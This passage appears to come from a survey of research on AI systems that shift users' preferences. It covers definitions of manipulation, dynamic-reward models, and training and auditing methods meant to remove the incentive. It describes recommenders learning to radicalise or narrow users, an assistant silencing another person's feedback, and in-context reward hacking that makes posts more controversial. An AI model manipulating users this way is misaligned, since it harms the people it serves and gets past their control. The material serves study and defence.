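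To distinguish systematic manipulation from accidents, Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this definition doesn't imply consciousness or excuse the designers. Some formal definitions compare an action with its alternatives according to the system's own model of the world, but language models don't have a world model that researchers can easily inspect. Another approach, based on work by Kenton and colleagues, is to change what the system's actions achieve and see whether its behaviour adapts. If the assistant stopped running the burger adverts once they no longer affected anyone's taste, it was probably running them for that effect.

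*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it, coercion if they know and don't agree, and possibly manipulation if they don't know. It is hard to decide what the person has to know. Most users don't understand how a recommender works, and asking whether it has changed them may prompt them to say yes.

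One definition counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it. Applying this definition requires a view about what would have happened otherwise and what "better off" means. If the comparison is with the person as they were at the start, even a news app that keeps its readers informed has harmed them. Some influence that bypasses deliberation seems beneficial. When a country registers people as organ donors unless they opt out, many more people are donors, largely because of inertia.

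The list does not include lies, because people can also manipulate others with true statements. For example, if I don't want you to board a plane, I can tell you about recent crashes.

Later definitions often treat covertness as the main feature of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as influencing what users believe, feel or decide without their noticing, to serve a goal they don't know about. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy but warns that relying on it can backfire. In the burger example, this could happen if the yearly assistant disclosed its aim in a notice that the diner accepted without reading. Nothing would then be hidden, but the diner's taste would narrow just as before.

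The criteria give different results for the three assistants:

| Test | Yearly assistant | Meal-by-meal assistant | Requested assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the diner direct and correct the change? | No | Partly | Yes |
| Has a simple measure replaced a richer value? | No, unless the diner starts chasing a score | No, unless the diner starts chasing a score | No |
| Does the assistant gain from changing the diner? | Yes | No | Yes, if it earns points for correct guesses |
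| Does it plan the change? | Yes, if it has learned to | No | It carries out the diner's plan |
| Is the change covert? | Yes | The diner may not notice it, but nobody is hiding it | No |
| Is it harmful? | Depends on how much variety mattered to the diner | Depends on how much variety mattered to the diner | Probably not |

Incentive is a poor guide to whether a change is acceptable, because the assistant that the diner instructed may gain from the change, while the one that causes an unwanted habit does not. Incentive is more useful for predicting which changes a system will learn to cause. Covertness and intent identify the yearly assistant, but they are little help with the diner who drifts into eating only burgers. Ammann's test is the only one that is useful in all three cases, although its answer for the meal-by-meal assistant is only "partly".

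### Scoring a person who wants two different things

All these tests apply to a change that someone has already described. An AI system that plans ahead also needs a way to compare futures in which the person wants different things. For an ordinary decision, such as whether to take an umbrella, you weigh the chance of rain against how much you mind getting wet. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* observes that such strategies don't immediately give guidance for decisions that may change what you care about, such as adopting a child or emigrating.

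In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues put this problem into a formal model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T and one reward function. The dynamic version is:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

T now denotes the rule introduced earlier, which updates the person's preferences along with the state of the world. Θ is the set of preferences the person could come to have, and each θ in it has its own reward function R_θ. Any event can therefore have several scores, one for each θ, and the model includes no rule for choosing among them. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every θ the person could reach.

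Their example of Bob and the conspiracy theories is ambiguous in this sense. At each step, the system either shows Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or leaves him alone, which returns him to his original views. The scores for each step are:

| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| By Bob's original preferences | 10 | −100 |
| By the conspiracy theorist's preferences | −100 | 100 |

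The original Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, even at times when he would enjoy them. The conspiracy theorist he becomes also wants his preference to hold if it changes, so he wants to see them even at times when he would have gone back to objecting.

The totals below compare real-time reward, which uses Bob's current preferences at each step, with scoring by his original preferences:

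| Number of steps | Never show them | Always show them, scored by Bob's current preferences | Always show them, scored by his original preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 |

Under real-time reward, the original Bob's objection counts only once, because after the first step he is no longer there to object.

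A defender of real-time reward could reply that the scores must be wrong, and that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad, the original Bob should score it at −1,000 or whatever outweighs the later gains. Carroll and colleagues answer that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and each version of Bob would keep changing his scores to outweigh the other's. Adding up the scores also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both versions, which philosophers dispute.

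An engineer could instead use a single reward function that treats Bob's preferences as part of the state of the world, but would still have to decide how it scores a moment that two versions of Bob would judge differently. The obvious choice is to use the preferences Bob has at that moment, which brings back real-time reward.

### Keeping people as they were

Scoring every step by Bob's original preferences removes the reason to convert him, as it did for the burger adverts. But this works only if the system learns his preferences before he is converted. If it learns them afterwards, it earns 100 points a step by keeping him a conspiracy theorist. If he returns to his earlier views and objects, the system ignores the objection and converts him again. Carroll and colleagues use the term "reward lock-in" for a system keeping one person's preferences unnaturally fixed. They adapted it from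 "value lock-in", the worry that advanced AI could fix the values of whole societies.

Relearning Bob's preferences every month might not help him, because he will keep saying he wants conspiracy theories as long as the system keeps showing them to him. In another example, a therapy chatbot learns what a client wants while the client still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It may then encourage those patterns, even if the client would have come to question them.

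However, scoring by a person's original preferences doesn't always keep the person from changing. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing poetry, but his assistant could motivate him to. By his original preferences, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though this changes his preferences and he then hates his life as a poet, rating it −10 at every step.

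Both ways of scoring can go wrong in a variant of the video game Overcooked. A person and a robot make soup together, and each soup requires three deliveries of onions and one of a plate. How much the person enjoys a delivery depends on which job they prefer, and doing a job shifts their preference halfway towards it. Suppose the person at first enjoys delivering only plates. A robot that uses real-time reward may block the plates until the person takes up onions, because someone who enjoys delivering onions gets three enjoyable deliveries per soup instead of one. A robot that uses the original preferences may stop the person from ever delivering onions, even when that would help the team, in case they start to enjoy it.

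### Eight objectives and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table below shows what each recommends for Bob, who starts with his original views and faces at least three steps, and for the would-be poet.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Bob | The poet | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Convert him | Leave him alone | Rewards changing people so that later steps score higher |
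| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Convert him | Push him into poetry, then stop at the last step | Ignores all objections that the person has dropped by the end |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Can lock people in, or push them into a life they come to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had by then without the system | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Can't help people improve on their natural course, and can still push them off it |
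| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the system must not alter how preferences develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Often allows little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, counting only the next step | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Makes systems less capable and still rewards clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | The designer must know which set is correct |
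| ParetoUD | Every set the person could reach | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Often allows nothing besides inaction |

People often judge an experience better afterwards, which is a reason to use final reward. But final reward makes converting Bob worthwhile even when there is only one step, because once he is a conspiracy theorist he scores his own conversion at 100. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the standard way of training chat assistants, in which people rate a reply after reading it. A reply that flatters or misleads them into approval scores just as well as one that deserves it. Final reward presumably also explains the odd recommendation for the poet, because if the system lets him stop at the last moment, he admires poets again when he does the scoring.

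Privileged reward would solve the problem if designers could find the right preferences. One of Ammann's readers argued that such preferences exist because people have basic values that shouldn't change, and only their views about how to serve those values change. Yudkowsky has suggested using what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach or measure such an ideal state, and are unsure whether a person has a single true reward function. Even if designers found the right preferences, a system could push people away from them, as happens with the poet.

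### Asking every possible self

The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy π has this property if every reachable set of preferences rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π when every step is scored using preferences θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one for which no other passing policy is better under some preferences and at least as good under all the others. This allows influence when every version of the person welcomes it. Bob's system may do nothing, because the original Bob scores any conspiracy theory at −100 and inaction at 10.

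One of the paper's examples suggests that requiring unanimity isn't strong protection. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, so he rates his situation at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The system can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, and then he drinks two. Every version of Charlie prefers this policy to inaction, so it passes, even though the anxious Charlie rates his situation at −5.

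This can happen because each version of Charlie judges how much he drinks while taking his level of anxiety for granted, and none of them judges whether he would rather be the anxious one. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly express preferences about which preferences to have, and they call this result hard to assess.

They conclude that all eight objectives risk either unwanted influence or so much caution that a system can hardly act. Designers will have to accept one of these risks or make difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. They don't prove that no other objective could do better, and their examples are small ones built to expose particular flaws.

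A more general argument in the paper's appendix supports the conclusion. Diana is resting on the couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to bother her. If it nudges her to exercise, she becomes energetic and wants it to nudge her whenever she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would side with the energetic Diana and with the original Bob, but no formula based only on the scores can do both.

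The argument relies on an incomplete description of the two cases, as Carroll and colleagues partly concede. If the model recorded how each change came about, or whether Diana had signed up for the nudges, the cases would no longer be identical. Ammann's test requires this information. Designers would still face the difficult judgement of which histories make a change acceptable, but they would be judging something that differs between Bob and Diana.

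### What counts as doing nothing

Five of the eight objectives fail in ways that don't depend on what would happen if the system did nothing. For example, optimizing real-time reward converts Bob, and optimizing initial reward makes the poet miserable. The evidence that some objectives are too cautious is less robust, because it comes mainly from constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, which both compare the system with a policy of doing nothing.

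It isn't always clear what that policy is. Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask whether the absence of a recommender means random recommendations, a chronological feed, a competitor's product or no platform at all. In the 2024 paper's clickbait example, the "inactive" system shows ordinary news, which the paper describes as a somewhat arbitrary choice.

The choice of default can reverse the result. Suppose Bob's platform already shows him conspiracy theories all day, and its owners treat that as the default. A new system that stopped showing them would raise the original Bob's score from −100 to 10 per step but lower the conspiracy theorist's from 100 to −100. Because the conspiracy theorist would be worse off, ParetoUD would require the platform to keep showing them. If Diana's default were instead a human trainer who got her off the couch every day, the same rule would allow the AI trainer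 to do so too. ParetoUD protects the default whether it is good or bad, so how cautious the rule is depends on which default is chosen.

### Which selves get a vote

ParetoUD also gives a veto to every self that the person could become under any policy open to the system, however unlikely. Oddly, this means that giving a system a new ability can rule out an action that was previously acceptable. Suppose an assistant could teach the diner to cook. The present diner scores the lessons 5 points above inaction, and the keen cook they would become scores them 8 points above. If these are the only reachable selves, the lessons pass. If the assistant could also run burger adverts, a burger-loving self would become reachable, and it would score the lessons 1 point below inaction because they take time away from burgers. The lessons would then fail, even though the assistant does not intend to run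 the adverts.

Under unanimity, each new way to change people can add a veto and never removes one. If a system could turn the diner into almost anybody, some possible self would object to each useful action. This is a large part of why unanimity looks so restrictive, and designers could relax it by requiring agreement from fewer possible selves.

That wouldn't help with Bob, whose original self already objects, and it shouldn't. With Diana, the result depends on which self is excluded. The nudges pass if the tired Diana has no vote and fail if the energetic Diana has none. For the cooking lessons, the designer would want to exclude the burger lover and keep the keen cook. The burger lover could exist only because of the adverts, but this is not enough to justify the exclusion, because the keen cook could exist only because of the lessons. The designer also has to decide that lessons are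 an acceptable way to change someone and hidden adverts are not.

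## Training methods that remove or limit the incentive

Once designers have decided which changes in a person are unacceptable, they still have to train a system that gains nothing by causing those changes. They can change what earns the system reward, shorten the period over which it plans, or change what it assumes about people. Most tests of these methods use simulated users under known conditions, so they do not show how well the methods would protect real people.

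### Forecasting the change and charging for it

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose forecasting before deployment how a new recommender would change its users' preferences. They train a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose, so that it can estimate a user's next preferences from that user's history. Researchers can't observe preferences directly, so they check the estimates against the user's next choice. This requires a choice model, an assumption about how someone with given preferences picks from the items on offer.

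The researchers test a new recommender by running it against the trained network. In each round, the network estimates a user's preferences, the recommender selects items, and the network simulates the user's choice, which is added to the history for the next round. Averaging many runs forecasts how users' preferences would change.

A forecast doesn't show whether a change is bad. The researchers therefore list a few "safe shifts", which they trust not to be especially harmful, and treat large departures from them as suspect. One is no change at all, so that the user keeps the initial preferences θ₀. The other is the natural preference shift, which they approximate with a recommender that shows random items. The penalty for departing from these turns the objective into a sum of three scores:

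r(xₜ; θₜ) + ν₁ r(xₜ; θ₀) + ν₂ r(xₜ; θₜⁿ)

Here xₜ is the item the user chooses at time t, and r is how much it engages someone with the given preferences. θₜ is the user's actual preferences at that time, and θₜⁿ is the preferences they would have had by then with random recommendations. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the size of the penalty. If an item appeals to the user only because the recommender has changed their preferences, its first score is high and the other two are low.

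The simulation used to test this gives the recommender an incentive to make users more predictable. Each user's preferences are represented as a direction on a circle. Users choose less erratically when their preferences point in some directions than in others, and less erratic choices raise engagement. The users began near 130°. With random recommendations, they mostly drifted towards a region around 80°, but a recommender trained for long-run engagement drove them towards a region around 270°, where their choices were more predictable. The table gives total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs.

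| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

With a long horizon, the penalty kept users much closer to the safe shifts. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company would notice it. The improvement in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise the sum shown there.

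These figures assume that the designers know exactly how users change. In practice, the designers would depend on the network's estimates, which were least accurate for the unpenalised recommender, the one that most needed checking. When the researchers trained an unpenalised long-horizon recommender inside the network's simulation, the network estimated the recommender's sum at 7.17, while the true figure was 3.36. Most of the error came from natural preferences, where the estimate was 1.48 and the true value was −1.83. The network was much more accurate about the penalised recommender (15.15 against a true 15.52) and still ranked the two correctly.

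A wrong choice model adds further errors. In the simulation, it also made the network worse at predicting choices. Designers can observe this, so they would get some warning, but it wouldn't reveal every error because different preferences can produce the same choices.

In the dinner example, suppose that the three scores have equal weight and that the diner's tastes wouldn't change naturally. If we divide the sum by three so that a perfect dinner still scores 1, nudging and serving a burger scores (0.85 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.45. Asking two questions scores 1 − 2c, where c is the amount each question subtracts. Without the penalty, some plan with a nudge was best whenever c was above zero. With the penalty, nudging is better only when c is above 0.275. But if the user model wrongly predicts that the diner would have drifted to burgers anyway, the natural-preference score also favours burgers,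 which removes much of this protection.

### Cutting one path to the reward

A recommendation can earn reward by attracting a click now, or by changing what the user likes, which leads to more clicks later. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) count only the first route in the system's score. They call preferences a "delicate" part of the world, meaning that a reward for them is hard to write and that deliberately influencing them can easily do harm.

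The designer picks a default action ā, such as showing a random item, and works out how the user's preferences would develop after it. The score for any other action a is then:

score(a) = expected reward if the system does a but preferences develop as they would after ā

The preferences that enter the score follow a default course that no action can alter, while everything else in the world responds to the action a as usual. The system therefore gains nothing by changing people's preferences. The designer can estimate the default course by simulating a trusted policy, by using a rule for how preferences usually develop, or by assuming that preferences stay as they are. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals fit this pattern, including the counterfactual repair for riggable learning processes.

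They illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person, while an agent scored as if the person stayed on the path takes the long way, because its score treats the short way as blocked whatever it does.

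If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent still takes the short way. When the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the clear path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. It is often useful for an agent to respond to changes it didn't seek. For example, a dinner assistant should notice when a diner comes back from a holiday with a new taste for curry. But the assistant will also adapt to a taste for burgers that it caused by accident.

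The method was less successful at keeping preferences steady. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on a simulated news recommender from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). In this simulation, users become more interested in whatever topic they see, and those who get good recommendations return more often. Path-specific scoring slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so their interests shift faster, whether or not the shift improves its score.

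Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do much harm. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable, since people already hear from many sides. But they also say that stability fails if the articles a user finds most interesting happen to be the ones that would radicalise them, because a recommender that only tries to interest the user will then radicalise them as a side effect.

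The score is also difficult to estimate. Beyond a single step, designers can't tell from experiments alone how much of an action's effect occurs through changes in people's preferences, so they need a simulation or extra assumptions. Errors in either can make the score inaccurate, but they don't give the system a new reason to change people, as long as the estimated preferences don't depend on what the system does.

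### When short-sighted training isn't

Krueger and colleagues found that training can give a system an incentive to change people for later gain even when it counts only the next reward, which would seem to remove that incentive. In their simplest test, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. If both have a variance of 1, predicting slightly above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes 1 from it a step later. The system can therefore reduce its total error by making a number more predictable, just as the manipulation shortcut reduces uncertainty about preferences by making people more predictable.

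Ordinary training almost never taught the systems to give the worse prediction that made later ones easier, because each update reduced only the current error. The researchers then added population-based training, a common method that trains many copies of a system at once and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. With large populations, the systems often learned to give the worse prediction. No individual system optimized for later predictions, but those that happened to make their own later predictions easier scored better and were copied. The same kind of selection occurs in the earlier example of a company that keeps whichever short-sighted recommender earns most over a year.

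In another test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains half a point now and loses a full point at the next step, so an agent that counts only the current reward should always defect. Population-based training often produced agents that cooperated. In three out of five runs, plain Q-learning agents also cooperated about 80–90% of the time, even though they gave future rewards no weight and were trained without population-based selection.

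Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between the agent's successive moves. The agent usually repeats its last move, so it mostly sees cooperation followed by the rewards of earlier cooperation, and defection followed by the rewards of earlier defection. Its value estimates for the two moves can then stay close, and it may never learn that defecting is better at each step. Setting the horizon to one step therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will behave as if only the immediate reward mattered.

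Their remedy, context swapping, trains several systems in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves them between copies at every step. If a system acts to make later steps easier, the benefit goes to whichever system takes its place. Swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to ordinary levels in both tests, although with ten learners and very frequent selection, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

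In the news simulation, population-based training made recommenders accurate sooner but also made users' interests drift more, and swapping didn't prevent this. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test, swapping at first slowed both learning and drift. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, which led to more drift than before.

### What a short horizon hides

Even a perfectly short-sighted system can influence people for the worse. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues separate three effects of the optimisation horizon, which explains why earlier researchers gave conflicting advice about it:

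- A short horizon puts some influence out of reach. A system can't learn a ten-step way of changing someone if its training looks only five steps ahead.
- It makes other influence less profitable, as with Bob, whose conversion to conspiracy theories pays only from the third step.
- It hides the long-term costs of influence, so harmful changes can look better than they are.

The earlier clickbait example shows the last effect. Suppose ordinary articles get two clicks a day from a user. Clickbait gets three on the first day but disillusions the user, who then clicks only once a day. A recommender that plans for one day chooses clickbait, while one that plans for three days avoids it, because clickbait brings 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 clicks over that period and ordinary articles bring 6. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

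In the dinner example, a short horizon removes the assistant's incentive to run a month of adverts, since they increase its reward only at later dinners. It also weakens its incentive to learn. If the assistant counts only tonight's dinner, asking two questions earns 1 − 2c and guessing earns 0.25. Once c is above 0.375, it stops asking and goes on serving the wrong dish three times out of four. If it counted ten dinners, asking would earn 10 − 2c, compared with 2.5 for guessing.

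Language models complicate the idea further. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that training a model to predict the next word seems short-sighted but improves its accuracy over the whole sequence, because later predictions draw on computations made for earlier words. The model's predictions can't change the training text, which is already written, so this improvement doesn't mean that the model has learned to steer conversations towards endings that are easy to predict.

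Influence may instead begin after training. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) shows that a deployed model can start to optimise an objective when its outputs affect the world and the results return as new inputs. In one example, an agent meant to raise engagement on Twitter looks back at its earlier posts and makes them more controversial. Training with a short horizon doesn't limit how many times a deployed agent can repeat this loop.

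### Learning from people who are still learning

Most methods for inferring preferences assume that people already know how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its example is someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers most. The person's true preferences never change, but their choices do, and a predictor has to infer the preferences from those choices.

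What the predictor can learn depends on how the person learns. Suppose we know only that the person's choices become nearly as good, on average, as always picking the best option. The predictor can then identify a best option by guessing whatever the person chose last. Its total error is at most one point more than what the person lost while learning. But it can't recover how much the person likes anything else. Someone who always orders burgers might dislike every other dish or like them all just as much.

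The predictor can do better if people choose liked options more often but still sometimes choose others. In the model Abdel Sadek and colleagues use, the probability of choosing a dish is proportional to e^(β × estimated enjoyment), where β measures how consistently the person picks what they expect to enjoy. The predictor can reverse this:

enjoyment of A − enjoyment of B = (1/β) × ln(share of A / share of B)

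For the diner who orders burgers 70% of the time and each other dish 10%, with β = 1, the inferred value of burgers is ln 7 ≈ 1.95 higher than that of any other dish. If the person keeps trying every dish and their own estimates converge to the true values quickly enough, the predictor's average error shrinks towards zero.

This doesn't protect against the manipulation shortcut. If adverts raised the diner's burger orders to 97% and cut each of the others to 1%, the formula would give burgers a lead of ln 97 ≈ 4.57 when applied to these later orders. The predictor would conclude that the diner had always preferred burgers this strongly, like the earlier robot that took preferences to be fixed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a predictor that only observes, and leave open what would happen if it could also act.

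With a model that allows tastes to change, such as the user model from the 2022 recommender study, an assistant could distinguish a nudged diner from one who has learned something, if the model's data included similar people who saw no adverts. But the same model would also show which adverts work, so it makes an assistant safer only if the assistant's objective doesn't reward changing people. When researchers trained the unpenalised recommender inside that user model, it served simulated users' initial preferences even worse than a recommender trained on the true dynamics, scoring −1.24 by those preferences compared with −0.08.

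### A prior that makes other people worth listening to

Some manipulation targets people other than the user. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* describes an example in which two people, each with an AI assistant, prefer different proportions of two vaccines. Each assistant learns from what people say they want. One assistant can poison the other assistant's user so that they give no feedback, which keeps the other assistant from learning a conflicting goal.

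The post proposes a shared value prior, an assumption built into the assistants that all people want similar things. What the other person says is then evidence about what an assistant's own user wants, so silencing that person destroys useful evidence. Suppose Ann's assistant believes that Ann and Ben have the same favourite dish. Hearing Ben's order would save it two questions, worth 2c, so it would silence Ben only if it gained more than 2c by doing so.

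Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this is a temporary solution at best. Once Ann's assistant knows her favourite, it has no use for Ben's order and no longer has a reason to leave him alone. Francis Rhys Ward, who wrote the post, had already listed this problem. He also noted that the assumption may be false, in which case Ann could get Ben's favourite dinner. An assistant could also learn something from manipulation, for instance by seeing whether a person gives in to a threat, or it might interrogate people to extract as much information as possible. Ward replied to Shah that modelling preferences as changing over time might keep the assistant uncertain for longer. That could help Ben, but an assistant that can change preferences might still gain by changing Ann's.

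### Keeping options open without guessing wants

An assistant that doesn't need to know what people want has no uncertainty about it to reduce. This is the attraction of empowerment, a measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It counts how many bits of control someone has over what happens next:

empowerment = the maximum of I(action; outcome) over all ways of choosing actions

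A diner who can order any of four dishes and reliably get it has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the assistant takes two dishes off the menu, one bit remains.

Yuqing Du and colleagues used the idea in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020) to train assistants that help people without first inferring their goals. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers and colleagues applied it to coding. Their assistant writes the predictable parts of a program and stops when the programmer has a real decision to make. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a comparison assistant 78% of the time.

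This design depends on predictability in a different way. If programmers fell into narrower habits, the assistant could easily predict more of their code, so it would write more of it and leave them fewer decisions. The study didn't test whether this happens over time.

Empowerment also doesn't capture the effect of the burger nudge. After a month of adverts, the diner can still order any of the four dishes, so the measure stays at two bits even if they never want curry again. The assistant therefore has no reason to run the adverts or to avoid them. The measure also doesn't reflect whether the options matter, since four brands of the same burger would give two bits as well. And some people want fewer options. Alice asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for fast food, which an assistant that maximised her options could not agree to do.

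In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner simulated assistants in spaces that several people share. An assistant that maximised one person's empowerment, or control, could significantly reduce another person's.

### Which methods block the nudge

The table applies each method to the dinner example. If a method keeps the original objective, the assistant still earns its reward by serving the diner's current favourite.

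| Method | Does it pay to plan the nudge? | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on preference shifts, equal weights | Only if c is above 0.275 | Needs a good forecast of the diner's tastes, and discourages welcome changes too |
| Path-specific score | No | The designer must estimate how tastes would develop by default |
| One-dinner horizon | No, if the adverts affect only later dinners | The assistant stops asking once c is above 0.375 |
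| Model of a diner who is still learning | Yes | Mistakes the effect of adverts for a discovery |
| Shared value prior | Yes, since it protects other people and not the diner | May serve Ann what Ben likes |
| Empowerment | No | The diner has to choose every meal |

The path-specific score is the most precise way to remove the incentive, because the assistant can still plan ahead and ask questions whose answers help it later. But it doesn't prevent a diner from drifting into eating only burgers when the assistant usually serves them. The penalty can discourage that drift, planned or not, because it lowers the score for serving burgers to someone who would otherwise have wanted curry.

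But the assistant has to predict the drift to avoid causing it. In the recommender simulation, the penalty worked much better with a long horizon than with a short one, and Carroll and colleagues describe the short-horizon version's behaviour as somewhat arbitrary. Shortening the horizon to stop deliberate manipulation therefore also makes it harder for the assistant to avoid changing people by accident.

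## Measuring influence, user control and legal limits

The company that trains a system decides whether to use any of these training methods. Regulators, researchers and users usually can't see or change the system's objective, but they can measure how the system affects people, demand controls over it and set legal limits on it. These safeguards can also address changes in people that the system has no incentive to cause.

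### How far a company can move people

Hardt and colleagues, who separated learning from steering in performative prediction, also propose a measure of how far a company *could* steer people. They define its performative power as:

P = max over actions f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is data about person u as things stand, such as what they order, and z_f(u) is what those data would be if the company took action f, such as deploying a new model. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, and E averages over random variation.

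In the earlier dinner app, promoting burgers converts 80% of the 75% of customers who prefer something else. If the distance is 1 when a customer's favourite changes and 0 when it doesn't, P is 0.6. P reflects the most powerful action available to the company, so it is still 0.6 if the company promotes salad, which converts only 40%, or has never promoted anything.

An auditor has to specify which people to study, which data about them matter, how to measure distance and which actions the company could take. The auditor then estimates the effect of an action, and any single action gives a lower bound on P. This doesn't require knowing the company's objective, how it pursues that objective or whether it succeeds. Hardt and colleagues take one such bound from a study of search adverts, in which moving an advert from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, a 21% increase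 on the second slot's usual rate. The bound assumes that the adverts one person sees don't affect what others click on. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the measure can also quantify the effect of something a platform has already done.

An auditor can sometimes run the experiment without the company's help. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange search results on volunteers' screens, and Stray and colleagues did much the same with social media feeds.

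The choice of data matters because a platform may have considerable power over today's clicks but very little over people's tastes. To measure power over tastes, an auditor would need something like people's choices from a neutral menu some weeks after the promotion ends. Even then, Hardt and colleagues regard high performative power as a reason to investigate further, since showing harm requires additional arguments.

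They also analyse what gives a company this power, using a model in which people adapt to a company's decision rule to get a better outcome. The company has the most power when it is a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each person. When two companies offer equivalent services, the power of each can fall to zero, which is an argument for making it easy to switch. However, people in the model know how much of a burden adapting is and leave if it is too great. A diner whose taste slowly narrows may notice no burden, so competition probably protects that diner less.

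### What an audit should record

Suppose two dinner apps each cut their prediction error from 75% to 15% over a year. One learned each customer's favourite from old orders, while the other promoted burgers and predicted "burger" for everybody. An auditor who sees only the drop in error can't tell which app has changed its customers.

The auditor could tell the two apps apart if each had kept a control group, a random set of customers who received no suggestions or promotions. The first app's predictions for these customers would still be wrong about 15% of the time, while the second's would be wrong 75% of the time.

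An audit should track diversity within each person separately from diversity between people, because the total can stay the same while both change. Suppose four regulars each order all four dishes on a menu equally often. A year after an app arrives, each orders only one dish, and no two order the same one. Every dish still makes up a quarter of sales, so total diversity is still two bits, but all of it is now between people instead of within them.

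An auditor should calculate the within-person figure over the same number of orders for each person, because someone who has ordered only twice can't show more than one bit of variety.

### A budget for influence

Measurement makes it possible to set a limit. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that a system may improve people's well-being only by means that keep its influence on their preferences within bounds. Let π be the system's policy and π₀ a baseline policy. The influence at time t is the distance d between the preferences that the person would be expected to have under each:

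Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

The proposal sets a budget B for the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period and a cap δ on Δ(t) at every step.

The budget counts a lasting change again at every step. Suppose an assistant introduces a diner to Thai food, and the diner's new taste for it keeps their preferences 0.1 away from the baseline every month. The assistant uses up a budget of 1 after ten months, even though it has changed nothing since the first. The paper presents the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits only the distance from the baseline, so a system could make the largest allowed change in a single step.

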